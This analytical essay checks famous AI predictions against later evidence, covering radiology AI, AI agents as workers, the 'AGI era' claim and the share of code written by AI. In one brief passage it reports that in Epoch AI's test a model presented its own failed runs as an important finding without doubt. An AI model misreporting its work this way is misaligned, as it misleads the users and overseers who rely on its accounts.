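Hinton's prediction about radiologists is easier to check because it concerns one profession. Reading scans is also digital work, since radiologists receive images and produce reports. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he then said that "it might be 10 years", a hedge people often leave out, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. His two deadlines were therefore 2021 and November 2026.

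In 2021 AI could help with particular diseases but couldn't read scans in general. For example, researchers at DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, built a tool in two weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It outlined damaged areas of the lungs on CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays) and estimated how much of the lung was infected. Nearly 600 medical institutions used it, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

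DAMO then built models for individual cancers. One, which looks for stomach cancer on CT scans, significantly outperformed radiologists, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Each new disease took the researchers at least two years, because they had to collect and label cases, then train and test a model. At that rate, a single team would need almost 300 years to work through 146 kinds of finding one by one.

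DAMO and a hospital in Hangzhou found a faster way to train a model on CT scans, using reports doctors had already written instead of labelling the images by hand. *RADAR*, a paper published in *Science* in September 2026, describes how the model learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and their reports. Early attempts at this had failed because the abdomen is crowded and the important abnormality is often small. The researchers watched radiologists check one organ at a time and built the model to do the same, matching each organ in the scan to the part of the report that described it.

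RADAR checks for 146 findings. Its average AUC was 0.913 in the hospital's own tests and about 0.895 at eight other centres. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. RADAR was also more accurate on average than all but three of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, and those three were senior radiologists.

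RADAR's result is strong evidence for Hinton on capability, and it arrived about two months before his later deadline. Doctors regard the abdomen as one of the hardest areas to read, so success there is more impressive than another tool for a single disease. But RADAR covers one type of scan of one part of the body, while radiologists also read X-rays, ultrasound and MRI scans of everything from brains to ankles. RADAR's developers also ran the comparison. As of 2026, AI did better than most radiologists on some important kinds of image, but Hinton's unqualified claim remained unproven.

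### Why a better reader still needs checking

A model can beat most radiologists on average and still be hard to use alone. If a model checks a healthy patient's scan for 146 findings and wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, it will raise about seven false alarms. Developers can make the model report fewer findings, but then it misses more disease.

It would be unfair to demand perfection from AI, since radiologists make errors too, at an average rate of 3% to 5% according to Knowable Magazine. An AI that made the same mistakes less often would be a good replacement, but AI tends to make different ones. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives the example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the nodules the tool missed. If the tool's misses were unrelated to the radiologists' misses, the tool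 and radiologists together would find 99.5% of nodules (1 − 0.05 × 0.10).

In practice the combination does worse than that, partly because people defer to the AI. In one study reported by Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them a wrong answer, so a hospital can't rely on a human check to catch all of the AI's errors.

By November 2026, AI was not yet dependable enough to do the whole job unaided. On 30 November, the medical software company Aidoc released a study of First Read, its product that drafts full reports from the images for a radiologist to finish. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the product as still "investigational".

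### More radiologists, not fewer

Radiologists use AI a great deal, but mostly as an aid. By early 2026 US regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Some of the radiology devices flag urgent scans, and others measure tumours or draft part of the report. When they used RADAR, the radiologists in the *Science* study cut their average reading time by 30.7% and caught about 10% more of the abnormalities.

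Employers haven't used these gains to get rid of radiologists. The AI Forecast Ledger cites a rise in the number of radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, or 17.3%. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over the past decade. The two figures cover different periods. The United States had 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

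*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco area. This shortage doesn't bear on Hinton's claim, because the missing staff are technologists who operate the scanners, and he was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

Demand explains part of the growth. An older population needs more scans, and doctors order more of them because AI has helped make them faster and cheaper. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The law also protects the job, because Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that switched to AI alone would lose that income however good the AI was. Radiologists also do work besides reading scans, such as advising colleagues and carrying out procedures.

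| | By 2021 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Wrong: AI handled particular diseases | Partly right: AI beat most radiologists on some kinds of scan |
| Reliability | Wrong | Wrong: radiologists still had to check its work |
| Use | Wrong: AI was an aid | Wrong: AI was a common aid, but the number of radiologists had grown |

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Hinton thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and that he now expected doctors and AI to read scans together.

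That explanation of the forecast is reasonable, but it does little to justify the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was also talking about radiologists' jobs when he compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Specialist training takes five or six years in the United States, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, new ones would have stopped qualifying in about 2022, leaving even fewer people to fill the posts that were vacant in 2026.

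There's also a case for training radiologists even if AI reads most scans. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argued that people can't safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to notice the machine's errors. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, worried that junior doctors, who could write reports close to a senior's standard with RADAR, would drop back to their old level without it. He wants them to read each scan before consulting the AI, which loses some of the time it saves.

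### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Three famous predictions are too few to show how AI forecasts usually go wrong. In their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, as Simon had. If people say "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, at least the first two groups must be wrong. A date that far off is also convenient for the speaker, because it's close enough to interest an audience but won't soon be proved wrong.

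Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in the spreadsheet, and they accepted the correction. The error didn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

But the cluster may partly reflect whose predictions the collectors found. Muehlhauser examined a similar collection of 65 forecasts that contractors had gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. About 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of the institute's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Contractors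 with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts. Modern surveys of researchers reduce this problem by choosing whom to ask before anyone has answered.

The same collection casts doubt on the idea that experts have always promised human-level AI in twenty years. It has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the same person. After the disappointments of the early 1970s, most researchers seem to have stopped naming dates. The excitement of the 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems.

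Many researchers were cautious even at the height of the early optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The other 42% thought such machines would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

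## Altman and Aschenbrenner: AI agents as remote workers by 2025 and 2027

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Seven months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much bigger claim with a later deadline. He expected that by the end of 2027 companies would be able to hire an AI as they would a remote employee.

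### Altman's two claims

Altman claimed that agents would start doing the work of employees, and that this would noticeably change what companies produce. The first claim is easier to meet, since a few agents in a few companies would be enough. The second could fail even if every office had an agent, for example if people spent the time they saved checking its work.

Altman wrote "may", so by the rule for hedged statements, his sentence isn't a prediction unless he said elsewhere that the event was likely. It's still useful to check both of his claims as if he had written "will". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was less cautious. According to Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Weil said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

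### General-purpose agents in 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the page and clicking. In July it built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT Agent, which was supposed to handle jobs such as making a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party.

The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* reports that ChatGPT Agent peaked at four million weekly paying users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. At its peak, about 0.6% of the 680 million weekly users did, or 11% of paying users. OpenAI also cut its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents by half, to $1.4 billion.

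People were still interested in AI, since ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled during 2025, from under 400 million in January, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* blames the loss on the agent's speed, reliability and security, and adds that many users didn't know what it was for or that it existed. Some of that is bad marketing, which is weak evidence of what AI could do. But the agent was also bad at ordinary computer work. In one case Newport describes, it spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects.

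Companies' results also showed little sign of change. In a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years (Fortune, 2026). This is only indirect evidence about output, because a company can produce more with the same staff. But if agents had joined the workforce in large numbers, more executives would probably have seen some effect on hiring.

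### The case for a hit in programming

Newport thinks the prediction failed but accepts that agents were good at programming. He describes Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as successes of "previous years" that had made the industry too optimistic about 2025. But Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May, so both count in favour of Altman's prediction for that year.

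A programmer could describe a change to Claude Code in ordinary English, and the agent would read the files, edit them, run the tests and try again if they failed, much as a junior colleague would. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about five hours of a person's work on software tasks. Altman wrote about "the first" agents, not agents in every profession, so his first claim can fairly be called correct for programming. His claim about output is less clearly correct, because faster coding doesn't necessarily mean that a company ships more or better software.

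| By the end of 2025 | Programming | Other computer work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right: agents could finish some tasks that take a person hours | Wrong: agents failed nearly all the freelance projects |
| Reliability | Wrong: programmers still had to check the code | Wrong |
| Use | Right about agents doing work, unclear about companies' output | Wrong: few people kept using general agents |

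The AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, under the heading "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", which leaves out Altman's "may". The ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links the case to a report on Meta's abandoned plan to replace workers with agents, which would have cut some teams by 60%. That suggests the ledger's test is whether agents replace staff, which is a harder test than Altman's words imply. The Meta report is from August 2026, so it's weak evidence about 2025. "Missed" is still a reasonable verdict on office work in general, but it doesn't reflect the success in programming.

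A prediction market on Altman's sentence, *Is Sam Altman right*, set an even harder test. It would settle as "yes" only if the news reported mass layoffs of knowledge workers because of AI, or if US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that go into it) grew by more than 5% in the year. Agents could transform hundreds of companies without raising national productivity growth that much. The market's 18 traders, betting play money, put the chance at 10%.

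Agents became much more popular in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Codex and ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, together had ten million weekly users, and that over a million people were using Codex for work outside software. If that counts as joining the workforce, Altman's first claim came true about seven months late, a delay factor of roughly 1.6. But the figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and a weekly user might have given an agent only one small job.

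### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner set out his forecast in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He took AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thought such systems could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. His "drop-in remote worker" would learn how the company works, message colleagues, use the same programs as everyone else, and work independently for weeks to finish a large project.

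His argument starts with computing power, or compute. The amount that companies used to train the best models had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude (10^0.5). Better algorithms were also reducing the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Together, these trends made "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected it to grow by another three to six by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, or a factor of 100,000. He called this four years of growth, but at tenfold a year it would take five, which is about the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027.

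Aschenbrenner's next step was to infer ability from compute. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size would probably produce models better than people with PhDs. This is the weakest part of the argument. The trends measure the resources that go into a model, not how much better it gets at a job with ten times the compute. School ages are also a poor scale for AI, since GPT-4 could beat most high-school students in exams but couldn't have done the weekend jobs that many of them have.

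Aschenbrenner also had to account for a shortage of training data. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public copy of the web, with duplicates removed, contained only about 30 trillion. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to get around this by having models learn more like students, who attempt problems, get feedback and try again. He admitted that progress might stall if this didn't work.

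More compute alone would give only a cleverer chatbot. To get a worker, companies also had to remove three handicaps, a process he called "unhobbling":

- GPT-4 was like a bright new employee five minutes after arriving, with no knowledge of the company. It needed some equivalent of a first month in the job.
- It could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. It needed to be able to use millions, the equivalent of months.
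- It was stuck in a text box, and needed to use a computer as a person does, including joining video calls and reading shared documents.

### Which steps have held so far

The deadline is 31 December 2027, so it's too early for a verdict, but several of the steps can already be checked.

The growth in compute seems to have continued. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips, in its largest training run so far. This fits his forecast but doesn't confirm his numbers, because total compute also depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run.

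The way around the data shortage worked at least partly as he expected. In May 2025 the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, had "finally worked" for language models. Douglas said the conclusive results so far were in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

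Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60%, and experts in the relevant field scored about 80%. OpenAI lists a score of 96% for Astra on a subset of these questions, so this prediction was correct.

Models can now work for far longer. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, got early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens testing it. The testers found that a single agent could stay on track over billions of tokens and do work they would pay a junior AI engineer to do, such as monitoring and restarting experiments and finding faults. Two days of this work cost about $100, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person.

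This is good evidence for the part of the forecast about AI engineers, though OpenAI had given the testers generous free use, and their price leaves out the cost of the person who sets the goals and checks the results. It also shows a problem with measuring work in tokens. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute and 40 hours a week, a billion tokens would be about 80 years of one person's thinking, but Astra clearly didn't do 80 years of useful work.

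The OSWorld scores show that models can operate ordinary desktop software, though not perfectly. OpenAI says Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar.

The first handicap, that models don't get the first month in which a new employee learns the job, has been the hardest to remove. Earlier versions of Codex summarised a long session when they ran out of room, and each summary could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep notes and search the earlier parts of the session. That helps with one long project, but it falls far short of learning over months which colleague to ask or what the boss dislikes. When Epoch AI had models gather their own context for its staff's tasks, it wouldn't have accepted any of the results without changes.

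In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards Astra as the intern. The March 2028 goal is three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline, so his date for automating AI research no longer looks extreme. Automating all remote jobs, which he also predicted, is much harder because they include many kinds of work that AI companies have less reason to focus on.

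Low use by employers before 2028 would be only weak evidence against his forecast, because he predicted that companies would struggle to fit the intermediate models into their work, and that use would jump once they could simply hire a complete AI worker. He also expected regulation and public choices to slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law. These expectations are plausible, but they mean his forecast has to be judged mainly on capability and reliability at the end of 2027.

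### Photo editing, flights and taxes

In the same interview, Patel pressed Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken on which computer tasks AI would be able to do and when, and their answers are unusually easy to check.

| Task | Deadline | Answer | Verdict on evidence up to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a day of a junior programmer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | May 2026 | Yes | Right |
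| Add three effects in a row to a chosen photo in Photoshop | May 2026 | "Totally" | Probably right |
| Book a flight | May 2026 | "Totally" | Right on capability, unproven on reliability |
| Do a person's taxes | May 2026 | Yes, but not with a high degree of trust | Probably right |
| Fill out company expense reports reliably | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" | Open |
| Notice when it is unsure and ask | End of 2026 | Yes, but not easily all the time | Partly right |
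| White-collar work in general | May 2030 | Automated | Open |

The best evidence on photo editing and travel comes from slightly after the deadline. At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI showed it booking a tennis court and said it could build a 3D city in Unity and an animated car transmission in FreeCAD and Blender. These programs are at least as complicated as Photoshop. But the videos were edited excerpts, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often an agent makes mistakes.

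Both men distinguished between filling in tax forms and getting them right. Douglas thought AI would be able to click through TurboTax, a popular tax program, but might well miss something. That was a good forecast. Astra can draft a return from a W-2, the form on which US employers report wages, but that is about the simplest case. Patel had asked about the much harder task of searching a person's email and Amazon orders and deciding which purchases were business expenses.

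When Patel asked whether AI would do all of that reliably by the end of 2026, Douglas said it would if someone at an AI company cared enough to train it. Patel had already called a similar answer "not a real prediction", and the objection is fair, because if the AI fails, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough. But the condition does show that he expected AI to get good at the tasks companies chose to work on, rather than at everything at once. Douglas said that AI companies had put programming first because it was valuable and easier to check, and that researchers were more impressed by a model that beat them at maths than by one that could build a spreadsheet.

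AI agents are still inconsistent about asking when they should. OpenAI says Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. But in Epoch AI's test, the same model presented its own failed runs as an important finding, without expressing any doubt.

The boldest forecast is about white-collar work. Bricken said people should expect its automation within five years even if AI research stalled, because these jobs pay enough to make it worthwhile to collect data on each task and train models on it. Douglas agreed. The forecast depends on companies being able to collect and grade good examples, which is harder for work such as managing a difficult client than for programming.

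### Brockman and "the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". This claim has no deadline because it is about the present. If it were true in Aschenbrenner's sense of AGI, the AI remote worker he predicted would have arrived more than a year early.

Brockman meant something looser. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) writes that Brockman described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept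 or spiritual concept". As with Altman's "may", some headlines left out the qualifications, including *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" on a podcast and said he would call it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026). In *Reflections*, he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Siegler also thought AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

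OpenAI's charter, however, has a definition of AGI that can be checked. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set Brockman's words beside the charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra didn't meet that standard, because much valuable work is physical, and even on digital work Astra matched the professional on only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's projects. High scores on office tasks with complete instructions support the "outperform humans" part of the definition better than the "highly autonomous" part, because a person still has to prepare the instructions and check the work.

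## Amodei: nearly all code written by AI within a year

Programming was the one field where AI agents joined the workforce in 2025. In March of that year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months and might be writing nearly all of it within a year. In January 2026 he suggested that AI could soon do most or all of a software engineer's job. AI companies have put more effort into programming than into most other office work, so if predictions with short deadlines are wrong about programming, they are probably wrong about other work too.

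### The words and the deadlines

Amodei made the first prediction on 10 March 2025 in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought the world was "three to six months" from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world where" AI writes "essentially all of the code". The latest deadlines are therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026. The 90% claim counts as a prediction because he said he thought it would happen. He hedged the claim about essentially all code with "may", as Altman did in his sentence about agents, so it's worth checking but doesn't count as a miss if it failed.

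He didn't say whose code he meant. That week, Fortune (2025) reported that he meant "all the code produced", which is the natural reading.

People who quote the prediction often leave out Amodei's next point, that programmers would still have to decide what an app was for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to the old and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still did those tasks, and he cited comparative advantage, as Simon had in 1960. But he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

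Amodei made the second prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. Some of Anthropic's engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", which means between July 2026 and 20 January 2027. He began with "I don't know", so this prediction is also hedged. But soon afterwards he told Dwarkesh Patel that he thought AI would manage end-to-end coding "in one or two years", which commits him to a deadline in early 2028.

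In the March 2025 interview, Amodei also predicted that in two, three or "maybe four years" AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including work that takes months. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%. The deadline is March 2029. Because he gave a probability, the forecast can be given a Brier score, which will be between 0.04 and 0.09 if he is right and between 0.49 and 0.64 if he is wrong.

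### What counts as code written by AI

Suppose an engineer asks Claude for 900 lines of small scripts, runs each once and throws them away. Claude also writes 100 lines of the company's product, and the engineer types another 100 by hand. Claude has written 91% of all the code (1,000 of 1,100 lines) but only 50% of the code in the product.

Programmers usually care about the second figure. They send finished work to colleagues as a proposed change, called a pull request, and if the colleagues accept it, someone merges it into the shared code. Merged code is easier to count than throwaway scripts and closer to what people mean by a programmer's output.

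Even a count of merged lines doesn't measure how much of the thinking AI did. If an engineer spends a morning working out exactly what a function should do and Claude then writes it in a minute, all of those lines count as Claude's. Patel made a similar point when he told Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines that computers run, yet nobody concludes that compilers do all the programming.

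### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic is the most favourable place to test the 90% claim. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. By May 2026 that share was more than 80%. Amodei was right to expect a huge and rapid change, which most people who laughed at him in March 2025 did not expect.

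But the predicted change hadn't happened by September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a wide range for something the company could have measured. About a month later, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, which had talked to Anthropic employees, published an estimate in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It put Claude's share of merged lines at roughly 50%, with a minority of teams at around 90%. If every useful script counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

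By January 2026 the reported shares of code written by AI were higher but still inconsistent. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code by hand for over two months and had shipped 22 pull requests in one day, all written by Claude. He put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson put it at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). So "essentially all" was true of some engineers before the March 2026 deadline, but not of the company as a whole.

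The May 2026 figure slightly understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. If half of the remaining 20% was generated this way, Claude wrote 80 of the other 90 lines in every 100, or 89%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experiments.

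AI's share of merged code was probably still below 90% 14 months after the prediction, assuming that Anthropic would have reported "more than 90%" if it could. Dividing 14 by the six months Amodei allowed gives a delay factor of at least 2.3. The factor could be as low as 1.2 if code is counted as broadly as possible, because Redwood Research thought the claim might already be true in October 2025.

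### Other laboratories and everyone else

There is much less evidence about other leading laboratories. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of their code, but one enthusiast's experience is weak evidence about a whole company. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces "most of the code at major AI companies", but "most" could mean 60%. The other laboratories probably reached 90% no sooner than Anthropic, which had a popular coding agent early and good reasons to use it for everything. A delay factor of about 2 or more is a reasonable guess for them.

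The claim was much less accurate for programmers in general. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from US programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Shares in other countries were lower. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* describes an analysis of 4.2 million developers, which estimated that AI wrote 26.9% of production code (code that real users depend on) between November 2025 and February 2026. Surveys of programmers give a higher figure, about 42%, partly because they combine code that AI wrote with code that people wrote with AI's help.

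The 26.9% was up from 22% a quarter earlier. At five percentage points a quarter, the share would reach 90% around early 2029. It will probably get there sooner, because agents have improved and spread since then. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent more than doubled after late 2025.

Amodei's prediction looks much more accurate when measured by the number of changes saved on GitHub. Programmers saved about one billion changes there in 2025, or 19 million a week. By mid-2026 the number had risen to 275 million a week. If people were still saving 19 million a week by themselves, AI would account for the other 93%. This is a crude estimate, since agents may save their work in smaller steps than people do, and a lot of what they save never becomes part of a product anyone uses. But it suggests that AI may have been producing 90% of new code by volume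 by the summer of 2026, about nine months later than Amodei predicted.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blog's review of the prediction one year on, goes further. The blogger had expected to laugh at Amodei but decided that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code by then. He gave no measurement, and the figures for production code at the time suggest a lower share.

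| Whose code | AI's share | By September 2025 | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Wrong | At least 2.3 (eight months late) |
| Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Nearly right | Between 1.2 and 2.3 (one to eight months late) |
| Other leading laboratories | "Most", with no exact figure | Unproven | Perhaps 2 or more (six months late) |
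| All programmers, production code | 26.9% in early 2026 | Wrong | At least 1.9, and probably over 3.5 (15 months late) |

The AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, which is correct given Amodei's wording. For Anthropic itself, the size of the miss is consistent with *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which found that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

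### Amodei's defence

Amodei has defended the prediction several times. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Many reporters included only the first remark.

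He gave a fuller defence in early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of steps in which AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then 100%, then does 90% and later 100% of the tasks engineers now do, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%.

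The complaint is fair, since he had said in the original interview that programmers would still have plenty to do. But a prediction that AI would soon write 90% of the code "at some places" was already nearly true when he made it, and wouldn't have made the news. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* cites the president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, as saying that a quarter of the founders in its winter 2025 group were generating up to 95% of their code with AI.

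Redwood Research was more worried by the defence than by the error. It argued that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his own forecast look right, so people shouldn't rely on his offhand remarks about such figures unless Anthropic backs them with something more precise. Anthropic has since published the merged-code figure and explained how it counts, which is roughly what Redwood Research asked for.

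Redwood Research treated Amodei's "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. A miss at 65% has a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but only about half what he would have got for saying 90%. Redwood Research also praised him for making short-term predictions that people can check, which is right, because a forecaster who names only distant dates can't be shown wrong for years.

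### Can AI do the whole job?

To test the Davos claim, we need to know whether AI can carry an engineering task from request to finished change. For about two years the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which checks whether a model's fix to existing software passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum within two years.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could score well by remembering the answers. Many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, and nobody could tell how much either contributed to a small difference between two models.

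A newer test, Real-SWE, is closer to an ordinary engineer's work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from the private code of companies, including a consumer finance company and an events app with more than 200,000 users. Because the code isn't on the public internet, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

In one task, a company's billing system is sending every invoice without tax, and billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a tax quote from an outside service based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business charges. If the tax service rejects an address, the system has to report the problem but still send the invoice. After the customer pays, the system has to file the sale with the tax service under the same invoice number. An agent could write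 tidy code for nearly all of this and still fail the task by taxing an exempt customer.

Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.2%. Each model tried each of the ten tasks eight times, so Fable 5.1 led Astra by only four successes in 80 attempts (31 to 27). Ten tasks are too few to rank models this close together or to estimate how much of the world's engineering AI can do, but the results do show that the best agents in September 2026 often failed at normal company work.

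Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own work Claude does. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of AI research and development work, meaning it did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

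The share of this work that Claude leads rose to 26% from less than 1% in February. If it keeps growing anywhere near that fast, Claude could be leading most of the work in 2027. The index isn't an exact test of the Davos claim, because it includes research as well as engineering, and research is probably harder to hand over. Another weakness is that Claude grades itself.

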